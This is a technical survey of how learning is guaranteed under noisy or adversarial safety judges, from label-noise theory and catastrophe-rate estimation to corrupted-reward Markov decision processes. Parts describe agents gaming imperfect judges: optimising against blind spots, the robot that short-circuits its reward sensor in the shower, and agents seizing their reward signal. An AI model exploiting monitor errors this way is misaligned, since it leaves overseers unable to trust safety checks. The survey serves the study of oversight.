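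Dividing by J makes the corrected losses more variable than the true ones. The main error term in Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee is proportional to 1/J and shrinks with the square root of the number of verdicts, so a learner needs about 1/J² times as many verdicts to reach the same accuracy. When the two rates are equal, 1/J² is the same as Angluin and Laird's factor.

When the judge's two error rates differ, a learner that ignores the noise learns more slowly and also puts the boundary in the wrong place. If a history has probability q of being catastrophic, the judge flags it with probability f + Jq. A learner that predicts the judge's more likely verdict flags the history when f + Jq is above 0.5, which in the example means when q is above 0.62. To flag every history with q above 0.5, the learner should flag whenever it predicts that the judge's chance of flagging is above 0.405.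 Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the two kinds of verdict differently has the same effect.

A designer who wants to flag any history with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being catastrophic needs a cutoff of 0.01079. The judge flags a certainly harmless history with probability 0.01, so the learner would have to predict the judge's behaviour to within less than one part in a thousand.

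### The same correction for rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applies the method to agents that learn from rewards. If the true reward is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the judge has the error rates from the example, the agent should receive −1.253 when the judge flags a history and +0.013 when the judge accepts it. With more than two levels of reward, a confusion matrix gives the probability that each true level is observed as each possible level. Multiplying the list of rewards by the inverse of this matrix gives the corrected values. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the model to continuous rewards.

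Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy when it learns from corrected rewards. With two reward levels, their bound on the number of samples increases by a factor of 1/J², which is about 1.6 in the example.

The correction matters less for ranking policies by safety than these results may suggest. A policy with catastrophe rate π receives a flag with probability f + Jπ, so the safest policy also receives the fewest flags, as long as m and f are the same for all policies. The correction matters when the agent weighs safety against its task. With J = 0.79, a penalty meant to be 1,000 per catastrophe is effectively only 790. If the judge gives a verdict at every step of an episode, false alarms also penalise a policy simply for keeping the episode going.

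In experiments, Wang and colleagues added noise to the rewards of simple control problems and Atari games. Across five Atari games, corrected rewards raised the average score by 84.6% at a noise level of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%, even though the agent had to estimate the error rates. But in Seaquest at 30% noise, the score with estimated rates fell from 409 to 262. These results are averages over many small rewards, so they are weak evidence about a single catastrophic episode.

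### Capping the miss rate

The same objection applies to every guarantee so far that bounds average error. If one history in a million is catastrophic, a rule that accepts everything easily satisfies ε = 0.01. To be sure of catching 90% of catastrophes, the learner would need ε = 0.0000001. For a million rules and η = 0.1, Angluin and Laird's formula then requires more than five quadrillion verdicts. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues extend their methods to other measures of success in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), so a designer can count some errors as worse than others.

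Neyman–Pearson classification is a more direct answer. It caps the rate of the more serious error and minimises the other within that cap. Here the designer would cap the share of catastrophic histories that the learned rule accepts, then make false alarms as rare as possible. The usual method first trains a scoring function that gives higher scores to histories that look more acceptable. It then scores held-out catastrophic histories and sets the cutoff high enough that few of them pass. Capping the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 held-out catastrophic histories, and a cap of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

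With a noisy judge, some of the histories kept for this purpose are false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that ignoring this is safe but flags more acceptable histories than necessary. A good rule accepts most of the false alarms, but the method counts each of these as a missed catastrophe, so it sets the cutoff too high. In one of the paper's examples, 85% of the histories flagged by the judge are truly catastrophic, and the scores of each class follow a bell curve, with means two standard deviations apart. With a target miss rate of 5% and unlimited data, the method would choose a cutoff that gives a true miss rate of 0.6% but flags 70% of acceptable histories. The cutoff for a true miss rate of 5% would flag 36%.

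Yao and colleagues correct the cutoff by estimating how much the noise inflates the apparent miss rate. Let u be the share of flagged histories that are truly catastrophic and v the share of accepted histories that are. The apparent miss rate exceeds the true one by

(1 − u)/(u − v) × (A − B),

where A is the share of judge-accepted histories that the rule accepts, and B is the share of judge-flagged histories that it accepts. The learner can measure A and B from the noisy verdicts, so it needs outside help only for u and v.

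That help must err toward underestimating the judge's noise. If designers think the judge is noisier than it is, the correction is too large, the cutoff drops too far, and the rule misses more catastrophes than the cap allows. If they underestimate the noise, the rule stays within the cap but raises more false alarms. Estimates that are right on average aren't good enough, because about half of them are too high. Yao and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and ask experts to supply underestimates. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) uses a statistical estimator for the noisy labels, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

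Both versions work poorly when catastrophes are rare. With one catastrophe per million histories, m = 0.1 and f = 0.001, only about 0.09% of flags are true. A rule that accepts at most 5% of the flagged histories must flag about 95% of acceptable ones. The correction could fix this in principle, but its multiplier (1 − u)/(u − v) is about 1,100, so an error of 0.0001 in measuring A − B changes the estimated miss rate by 11 percentage points.

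### Estimating a policy's catastrophe rate

Sometimes designers don't need to know which histories are catastrophic, only how often a policy causes a catastrophe. If that rate is π, the judge flags catastrophic histories with probability 1 − m and acceptable ones with probability f, so the share of histories it flags is

p = (1 − m)π + f(1 − π) = f + Jπ.

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f)/J.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models. If a judge with m = 0.2 and f = 0.01 flags 179 of 10,000 histories, the estimated catastrophe rate is (0.0179 − 0.01)/0.79, or 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows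 like 1/J².

When catastrophes are rare, a mistake about f matters much more than a mistake about m. If the true m is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, J is between 0.89 and 0.69, and the estimated rate changes by less than 15% either way. But a mistake about f shifts the estimate by a fixed amount, however small the true rate is. Suppose the judge flags 1.0079% of histories. The policy causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 episodes if f is exactly 0.01, but never if f is 0.010079. Designers who know f only to within 0.0001 can't tell which is true, let alone detect a rate of one in a million.

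Checking the judge more can reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. Measuring an f of 0.001 to within 0.0001 takes about 400,000 histories known to be acceptable. A useful estimate of a one-in-a-million rate would require measuring f to within 0.0000001, which takes about 400 billion. The value of f must also stay constant throughout the checking, and Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating it from histories of the same period as the ones they want to measure.

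Having experts check every flag removes the false alarms and requires far fewer histories. The catastrophe rate is then the share of histories with a confirmed flag, divided by 1 − m. With m = 0.1 and f = 0.001, estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10% (one standard error) would take about 110 million histories and 110,000 expert checks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this approach to estimate the share of histories in which a benchmark for AI agents violates a given criterion. Because it assumes violations are far more common than one in a million, it needs only 147 histories if the grader catches 95% of them, and 292 for the same precision if the grader catches only half.

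Experts can save effort by checking only a sample of flags. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the failure rate by multiplying the flagged share by the fraction of flags that are true, then dividing by the fraction of failures caught. It computes both fractions once, from labelled examples, and assumes they stay the same for new data. That is risky for a policy in training, because the fraction of flags that are true falls as failures become rarer.

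However, checking flags doesn't reveal m, and the calculation fails if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model judged conversations with an AI agent that handled customers' transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With p = 0, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less for any f, so only the human review could show that something was wrong.

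### Certifying that the rate is low

A regulator or a developer may only want assurance that the catastrophe rate is below some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that takes the judge's errors into account. People label a small set of histories, which gives estimates of m and f. The judge alone labels a much larger set. A policy with a catastrophe rate of exactly α would have a flagged share of f + Jα, so the policy passes if its flagged share is far enough below that value. The required margin depends on chance variation in the large set and on the uncertainty in m and f. For a 5% risk of passing an unsafe policy, it is 1.645 times the square root of

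p(1 − p)/n + α²m(1 − m)/n_C + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n_A.

Here p = f + Jα, n is the number of histories that only the judge labels, and n_C and n_A are the numbers of catastrophic and acceptable histories that people have labelled.

Suppose again that m = 0.2 and f = 0.01, with n = 100,000, n_C = 100 and n_A = 1,000, and that the limit is 1%. The judge would flag 1.79% of the histories from a policy exactly at the limit. The margin is 0.52 percentage points, so a policy passes only if the judge flags less than 1.27% of its histories, which corresponds to an estimated catastrophe rate of 0.34%. About 97% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in f, so a larger set of judge-labelled histories would hardly help.

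For a limit of 0.1%, the threshold drops to about 0.56%, which is below f, so even a policy that never causes a catastrophe would almost certainly fail. To give that policy an even chance of passing, people would have to label about 81,000 acceptable histories. If they instead labelled the policy's own episodes, about 3,000 in a row without a catastrophe would be enough to certify it. When the limit is low, a judge that errs is therefore a poor substitute for human labels.

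Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their test is more likely to pass a safe policy than a test using only the small human-labelled set. With m = 0.2 and f = 0.01, a policy just under the limit meets this condition only if its failure rate is above roughly 2%. Their experiments were in a range where the judge is more useful. In the synthetic experiment, for example, the limit was 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. The test kept the risk of passing an unsafe model near 5%, and with good judges it passed more safe models than the test using only human labels. Prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling m and f, usually did better still.

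Their guarantee also weakens for rare failures. The 5% is exact only for large samples, and the extra error shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of failures people have labelled. If 0.1% of histories are failures, a random set of 100 contains no failures more than 90% of the time, which leaves nothing from which to estimate m. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact methods instead.

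*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that reusing the same measurements of m and f for many policies can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose policy X causes catastrophes in 1% of episodes and policy Y in 0.5%, but Y's behavior doubles the judge's false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.02. With m = 0.2, the judge flags 2.39% of Y's histories. An estimate that uses the f measured on X puts Y's catastrophe rate at about 1.8%, so the safer policy looks worse. The hardening loop changes the policy in every round, so old measurements of f are especially doubtful there.

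### Learning the error rates from the verdicts

All these corrections require m and f, or at least bounds on them. The flagged share alone doesn't determine them, because p = f + Jπ is one equation with three unknowns. A flagged share of 1% could come from a harmless policy and a judge with f = 0.01, or from a policy that causes a catastrophe in one of every 80 episodes and a judge with f = 0 and m = 0.2.

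The learner can infer more from the verdicts if it also sees the histories. In Angluin and Laird's model, the correct rule disagrees with a share η of the verdicts and every other rule disagrees more often, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates η. Their procedure starts with the guess that η is below 1/4. If no rule fits the verdicts well enough to support this, it tries 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger sample each time. With high probability, it soon finds a valid upper bound. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out that the procedure can still return a bound that is too low if chance makes some rule look much better than it is.

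When the error rates are unequal, the learner needs to find histories whose status is certain. The judge flags a history with probability f + Jq, which is f if the history is certainly acceptable and 1 − m if it is certainly catastrophic. If both kinds exist, the lowest and highest flag probabilities in the data are f and 1 − m. Theorists call a slightly weaker form of this condition mutual irreducibility. The learner can't confirm from the verdicts that the condition holds. If every history of some type of driving carries a small real risk, the learner will count that risk as part of f.

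Error rates can also be estimated from repeated verdicts. Wang and colleagues take a majority vote over repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation, then count how often single rewards differ from the vote. This requires the true reward to be the same each time and the errors to be independent. A persistent judge gives the same verdict every time, so the method would estimate its error rates as zero.

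All of these methods also assume that errors are equally likely for every history of the same class. Angluin and Laird give an example of what can happen otherwise. Adapted to catastrophes, it supposes that every history is catastrophic and is one of two kinds. The judge misses 60% of the first kind, which makes up a tenth of all histories, and 48% of the second. Overall it is wrong 49.2% of the time, still less than half, so the correct rule, which flags both kinds, disagrees with that share of the verdicts. A rule that flags only the second kind disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner prefers it, however many verdicts it collects. The learner would then report a noise rate of 47.2%, which is a permitted value, and accept every catastrophe of the first kind.

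## Verdicts flipped by an adversary

Errors that cluster on one kind of history can do more damage than the same number spread at random. To find the worst case, theorists assume an adversary places the errors and ask what a learner can still achieve.

### Two worlds that look the same

In 1985, Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, proposed one of the harshest versions, now called malicious noise. With probability 1 − η, the learner receives a history drawn from the true distribution with the correct verdict. Otherwise, an adversary chooses both the history and the verdict. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of histories and the learner's internal state.

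Such errors can arise without malice. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, mention an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable transmission equipment. They assume worst-case errors so that a guarantee doesn't depend on the errors having a convenient form.

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless η is below ε/(1 + ε). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* gives a short version of the proof, which adapts easily to catastrophes. Suppose a car produces only two kinds of history. A share 1 − ε are uneventful drives, which are acceptable, and a share ε are close passes of a cyclist. The learner doesn't know whether close passes are catastrophic. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it shows the learner a close pass with the wrong verdict:

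| What the learner sees | Share if close passes are catastrophic | Share if close passes are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful drive, accepted | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| Close pass, flagged | (1 − η)ε | η |
| Close pass, accepted | η | (1 − η)ε |

At η = ε/(1 + ε), (1 − η)ε equals η, so the two columns are identical. A learner that judges close passes correctly in one world misjudges them in the other, and that mistake alone is an error of ε. More examples or faster computers don't help, because both worlds produce the same examples at the same rates. An adversary with a larger η can achieve the same effect by being honest part of the time.

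A learner can come close to this limit. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite set of candidate rules, the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample has an error below ε if η is below ε/4. Getting closer to the limit takes more data. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between η and the limit, and d measures how rich the class of rules is.

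### A target of one in a million

The adversary may corrupt up to about 9% of examples if the target error is 10%, but only one in 1,000,001 if the target is one in a million. A judge that is wrong about 51 of 1,000 histories, like the one in this report's first table, makes about 51,000 times as many errors as that second limit allows. Even with a judge at half that limit, the learner would need roughly 200 million examples for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

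Designers would also have to know that their judge is this reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it errs less than once in a million verdicts, they would have to check about three million verdicts and find no errors. Whoever checks the verdicts would have to be more reliable than the judge.

These are limits of information, so they apply to any learner. Learners that must finish in a reasonable time may tolerate even less noise. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a general method, also due to Kearns and Li, that lets an ordinary efficient learner tolerate a noise rate of about log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples it needs without noise. The learner draws fresh samples of s examples until one contains no corrupted examples. If s is 100 million, the method tolerates one corrupted example in about 5.4 million. At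 that rate only about one sample in 100 million is clean, so the method is "efficient" only in the sense that its running time grows polynomially.

Kearns and Li's original version avoids the tiny target. Their learner draws catastrophic and acceptable examples from two separate sources, and its rule must do well on each, so ε can cap the share of catastrophes that the rule accepts. A cap of 5% requires fewer than 4.8% of the examples in each source to be corrupt, which is far easier to meet than a limit of one in a million.

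A clean source of catastrophes is hard to find. In the earlier example with one catastrophe per million histories, nearly all the judge's flags were false alarms. Even with Carey's method of sampling where catastrophes are likely, about 10% of the flagged examples were corrupt. People would have to check the flags before the learner used them.

Training on flagged histories alone is also a mistake. For rules that require every feature in a chosen set to be present, Kearns and Li prove that a learner with only one kind of example can't tolerate a noise rate of ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of features. With 101 features and ε = 0.1, that rate is 0.1%. The limit applies even to random flips, although a learner with both kinds of example can tolerate random flips at any rate below 1/2. The hardening loop adds only flagged histories to the training data, so designers have good reason to add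 accepted ones too.

### When the adversary can change only the verdict

In malicious noise, the adversary chooses the history as well as the verdict, whereas a judge normally only gives verdicts on the histories it receives. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* considers an adversary that can change only the verdict, and gets the chance to do so with probability η on each honestly drawn history. A learner with enough data and computing power can then tolerate any η below 1/2. In the cyclist example, the verdict on close passes would be right with probability at least 1 − η, so the two worlds would look different.

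This tolerance disappears if the adversary can choose which verdicts to flip. Suppose it picks a group of histories containing a share ε of the total and flips slightly more than half of the verdicts in that group. The rule that disagrees with the fewest verdicts may then get the whole group wrong. The adversary has changed little more than ε/2 of all verdicts, or about one in two million when the target ε is one in a million.

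A blind spot in the judge has the same effect as an adversary. Apart from any other errors, a judge whose blind spot covers one history in a million is right 99.9999% of the time, but the learner still learns to accept every catastrophe in the blind spot.

In the nasty noise model, an adversary sees the whole data set and then picks which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this model with malicious noise. For rules that don't randomise, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise and 2η with nasty noise. So when η is small, letting the adversary pick the examples only about doubles the error.

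The difference can be much larger for efficient learners. Blanc and colleagues show that if a learner can rely on knowing the distribution of histories, the rate of malicious noise it can tolerate may exceed the rate of nasty noise it can tolerate by any factor. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. If the learner must work for every distribution, the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent.

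### Massart noise

Massart noise is a milder model, in which the adversary sets a separate error probability for each history, up to a cap η below 1/2. The model therefore allows some histories to be harder to judge than others, as they are for human reviewers. Random flips are the special case in which every history has an error probability of exactly η.

The cap guarantees that the more likely verdict on every history is the right one. The correct rule therefore still disagrees with the fewest verdicts on average, so a learner with unlimited computing power can find it. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give the number of verdicts this takes for rules based on M features. Ignoring constants, it is

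M ln(1/ε) / ((1 − 2η)²ε).

Here ε is how much more often the learned rule disagrees with the judge than the correct rule does. For small η, ε is almost equal to the learned rule's true error. With M = 100, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.000001, the formula gives about 1.4 billion verdicts. So a judge that is wrong up to 1% of the time on every history provides enough information to learn a rule that is wrong once in a million.

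Extracting that information is the hard part. Most of the research concerns halfspaces, which are among the simplest rules. A halfspace multiplies each feature of a history by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the history if the total passes a threshold. Efficient methods for learning them have existed for decades when verdicts are perfect, and since the 1990s when verdicts are flipped at random. Whether an efficient method exists under Massart noise was an open question from 1988 until 2019. Until then, nobody knew an efficient way to get the error down to even 49% when the judge was wrong at most 1% of the time.

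Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, found an efficient algorithm with an error of at most η + ε. With random flips, a learner can correct its loss for the noise because the noise has a known average effect on every history. With Massart noise that effect varies in a way the learner doesn't know, and minimising a single standard loss over all histories can fail badly. The new algorithm therefore works in stages:

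1. It fits a halfspace with a loss that penalises mistakes in proportion to their distance from the boundary, and rewards correct answers at a lower rate.
2. The halfspace may do badly overall, but it does well on histories far enough from its boundary. The algorithm uses the data to find a cutoff beyond which the error is at most η + ε.
3. It keeps the halfspace's answers beyond the cutoff and repeats the process on the remaining histories.

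The result is a list of halfspaces, each classifying some of the histories. The error η + ε is the rate of disagreement with the judge's verdicts. Up to a share η of those verdicts can be wrong, so the error measured against the truth is only guaranteed to be at most 2η + ε.

### Why efficient learners stop at η

Later work showed that this error is probably close to the best any efficient algorithm can guarantee. The first results covered statistical-query learners, which work from estimates of probabilities instead of individual examples. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) ruled out an error much smaller than η for efficient learners of this kind. Nasser and Tiegel then ruled out any error below η, even if almost all verdicts are noise-free.

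Nasser and Tiegel's hard cases are discouraging for catastrophe detection. With η = 0.01, one of them amounts to a judge that flags 1% of histories. Nearly all its flags are correct, and it never misses a catastrophe. A rule that ignores the verdicts and accepts everything disagrees with this judge only 1% of the time, and no efficient statistical-query learner can be sure of doing better.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the limit to all efficient learners, though only up to a constant factor. Their proof assumes that it is very hard to distinguish slightly inaccurate equations with a hidden solution from random numbers. This problem is called learning with errors, and many encryption systems designed to resist quantum computers rely on its difficulty. Recent challenges have not refuted the assumption.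 In 2024, a researcher announced a fast quantum algorithm for the problem but withdrew the claim within days because of a bug, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents an algorithm, found mainly by an AI model, for a related problem, but the algorithm needs too many samples to attack standard learning with errors.

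The limit doesn't apply when the judge's errors are so rare that a sample is likely to contain none. The learner can then choose any halfspace that agrees with every verdict. With 100 features and a target of one in a million, the learner needs about 100 million verdicts, so the judge would have to be wrong much less than once in 100 million verdicts.

Recent work has made learning more efficient and extended it to new settings, but hasn't removed the limit. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) concludes that Massart noise is no harder than random flips in terms of the number of verdicts needed when no history lies too close to the boundary. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, get close to the best possible error if the features follow a bell curve. Their algorithm also tests the data, and either certifies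 its result or rejects the data. But it needs more steps as one class becomes rarer. Even without the test, the number of steps in the best known method grows like the number of features raised to the power ln(1/γ), where γ is the share of the rarer class. Ignoring constants, that power is about 2 if a tenth of histories are catastrophic and about 14 if one in a million is.

### What an error of 1% is worth

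An error near η = 0.01 would be good for a spam filter, but it is 10,000 times too high for a target of one in a million. If catastrophes make up less than 1% of histories, a rule with an error of 1% may miss all of them. Designers could reach the target by collecting more verdicts if the flips were random, but under Massart noise more verdicts reduce only ε, and the guaranteed error never falls below η.

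The guarantee limits missed catastrophes more tightly when more of the training histories are catastrophic. If half are, a true error of 2% means that the rule misses at most 4% of catastrophes. But the learned rule always gives the same answer on the same history, so its misses persist, and an agent trained against the rule may find them.

A better remedy is to reduce η itself. If the judge's errors are independent from one verdict to the next, designers can ask for seven verdicts on each history and take the majority. With η = 0.01, the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.00000034, so the guarantee of 2η falls below one in a million. Repetition doesn't reduce persistent errors, because the judge makes the same mistake in every verdict.

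### When a judge is like an adversary

Massart noise requires the judge to be right more often than not on every history. Strictly, a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same history meets this requirement only if it is perfect, because its error probability on each history is either 0 or 1. The model may still fit if the learner sees only some features of each history and the judge is right about most histories that share those features. Mohammadi's best support-desk judge fails even this looser test, because it almost always missed three wordings of an invented promise. A learner that can recognise those wordings would learn to accept them.

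The harsher models matter when training affects which histories the learner sees. Suppose a judge misses a catastrophe in 0.1% of the histories an agent might produce, and these histories earn more reward than any acceptable one. If the agent tries 1,000 histories in each situation and learns from the accepted one with the highest reward, about 63% of the examples it learns from are missed catastrophes, up from 0.1% without the search, even though the judge is no worse. This resembles nasty noise, because the search compares all the candidates before picking one.

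Such a search is weaker than the theorists' adversary because it has no access to the correct rule and finds only errors that the agent can produce and that benefit the agent. The impossibility proofs also assume the least favourable distribution of histories, which a real task may not have. They therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but don't show that a particular learner will fail. The positive results, such as Kearns and Li's tolerance of ε/4, hold whatever causes the errors, as long as designers measure the error rate on the histories that the search selects.

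That rate can change as the agent learns. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose histories and verdicts shift by at most Δ from one round to the next. Its efficient algorithm has an error of about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, where γ is now the smallest distance between a history and the boundary. With Δ = 0.000001 and γ = 0.1, the drift adds about 10 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Unlimited computing power would reduce this to about 1 point, which is still 10,000 times the target of one in a million. The hardening loop may also shift an agent's histories by much more than this Δ in a single round.

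## Corrupted rewards in a Markov decision process

Unlike a learner that fits a rule to labelled histories it is given, an agent in training produces its own histories, so it can find ones that the judge gets wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what such an agent can guarantee in the worst case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

### True reward and observed reward

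A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and these two together fix the probabilities of the next state. In a corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. It sees the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where the corruption function C_s turns the true reward of state s into the reported one. If nothing is wrong with s, the function leaves the reward unchanged. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. The same model covers software bugs, supervisors who misjudge, and agents that take control of their own reward signal.

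The corruption function doesn't change over time, so its errors persist. The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Regret is how much less true reward the agent gets than the best policy for the actual world would. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across the possible worlds.

### Histories as states

This applies to a judge of catastrophes if each state stands for a history that the agent can produce. The true reward is the task reward if the history is acceptable and 0 if it is catastrophic. The observed reward follows the same rule but uses the judge's verdict. A missed catastrophe raises the observed reward from 0 to the task reward, and a false alarm lowers it to 0. If a car speeds past a school and arrives early, and the judge misses the speeding, the observed reward might be 0.9 while the true reward is 0.

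The translation loses the distinguishing feature of a catastrophe, which is that it can't be undone. Everitt and colleagues' main positive results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their learners explore until they have visited every state, so they would cause every catastrophe at least once. This barely affects the average regret but would count as immediate failure in Christiano's model. The corrupt reward model therefore fits training in a simulator, where each episode starts afresh, much better than real use.

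### A mirror image for every world

Everitt and colleagues first prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world has the true reward 1 − R(s) in each state, and its corruption function first undoes this reversal and then applies C_s. The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore

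C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

the same as in the original. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, and over t steps they add up to t.

Let H be the highest total true reward that any policy can collect in the original world, L the lowest, and G what the agent collects. In the mirror world the worst policy becomes the best one and collects t − L, while the agent collects t − G. The agent's two regrets are

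H − G in the original world, and

(t − L) − (t − G) = G − L in the mirror world.

They add up to H − L whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least (H − L)/2. Since H − L is the regret of the worst policy, choosing the world where this gap is largest proves the theorem.

The factor of one half appears because an agent can hedge. Suppose the robot can stay in the shower or the kitchen, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.5 per step on average, whichever room is worth 1, whereas a robot that always picks the wrong room loses 1. Hedging works less well with more options. If the agent can move freely among n states, it spends at most 1/n of its time in at least one of them. With unrestricted corruption, its observations are compatible with a world where that state is worth 1 and all the others 0, so its average regret in that world is at least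 1 − 1/n.

If the only rewards are 1 for acceptable histories and 0 for catastrophic ones, the mirror world swaps the two kinds of history and leaves the judge's verdicts unchanged. The miss rate m becomes 1 − f, the false-alarm rate f becomes 1 − m, and J changes sign. Designers who know that J is positive can therefore rule out the mirror world.

One independent check can also rule it out, if designers know that the reports are either all right or all reversed. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models use such a check. A scorekeeper reports which of two options pays a point. After four rounds, the payouts may have swapped, and the scorekeeper may have begun to reverse every result. The prompt includes the verified result of one later round, which settles whether the scorekeeper is honest. Qwen2.5-72B recognised a dishonest scorekeeper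 every time, but it accused an honest one in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. It had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do better.

A check like this is much less useful when the judge is wrong about only a few histories, because the result for one history doesn't carry over to the others.

### Two wrong states in a hundred

Learning is hopeless if corruption is unrestricted, so Everitt and colleagues limit it. They assume that designers know some states to be safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but all their examples violate this.

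They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state and stay there. States with high true reward are plentiful too, because for any number δ, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. For example, at most half of them have a true reward below 0.5.

Even so, two natural agents can fail almost completely. One maximises the observed reward. The other starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely, treats observed rewards as evidence, and maximises the true reward it expects. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with q of at least 2, both can have a long-run average regret of

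1 − 1/(number of risky states).

With 100 risky states and two corrupt ones, this is 0.99 per step.

To see why, suppose that the agent can move between any two states in one step, and that the 100 risky states show observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. After exploring, the agent settles on a favourite. For the agent that maximises observed reward, this is the state showing 1.00. Two worlds fit what it has seen:

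| | Observed reward | True reward in world 1 | True reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's favourite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The state that looks worst | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| The other 98 states | 0.02 to 0.99 | As observed | As observed |

World 1 has no corruption, and world 2 has two corrupt states. The agent stays in the same preferred state in both worlds. In world 2 it earns 0.01 per step when it could earn 1.00. World 2 still counts as easy because the two states have only exchanged rewards. The agent can't do better by moving to a safe state, since every safe state in this construction is worth 0.01.

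Reasoning about corruption doesn't protect the second agent, because its beliefs after exploring depend only on what it has observed. If those beliefs lead it to favour the state with an observed reward of 0.60, there is a possible world in which that state's true reward is 0.01 and the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1.00. The proof doesn't cover an agent whose beliefs are so evenly balanced that it never has a single favourite state, but Everitt and colleagues note that almost all beliefs produce one.

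The theorem shows that a bad world exists, not that it is likely. If two errors fell on random states, a state chosen in advance would be corrupt only 2% of the time. But an agent that maximises observed reward chooses after the errors have occurred, and an error that inflates a state's reward to 1.00 can lead the agent to choose that state. Everitt and colleagues observe that in all their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

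### If the judge errs in only one direction

World 2 contains one state that looks better than it is, like a missed catastrophe, and one that looks worse than it is, like a false alarm. One of these errors alone does much more damage than the other alone.

Suppose that only overrating is possible, so that the state showing 0.01 really is worth 0.01. The favourite is still worth only 0.01, and the best of the other states is worth 0.99, so the agent loses 0.98 per step instead of 0.99. (Strictly, this world has one bad state too many to count as easy. In an easy world some state is truly worth 1.00 and must also show 1.00. An agent that settles on the wrong one of the two loses 0.99, and one that alternates between them loses about half as much.)

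Everitt and colleagues found the same effect when they placed a learner in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four others had a true reward of 0.9. With all four present, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 after a million steps, but a true reward of 0.009.

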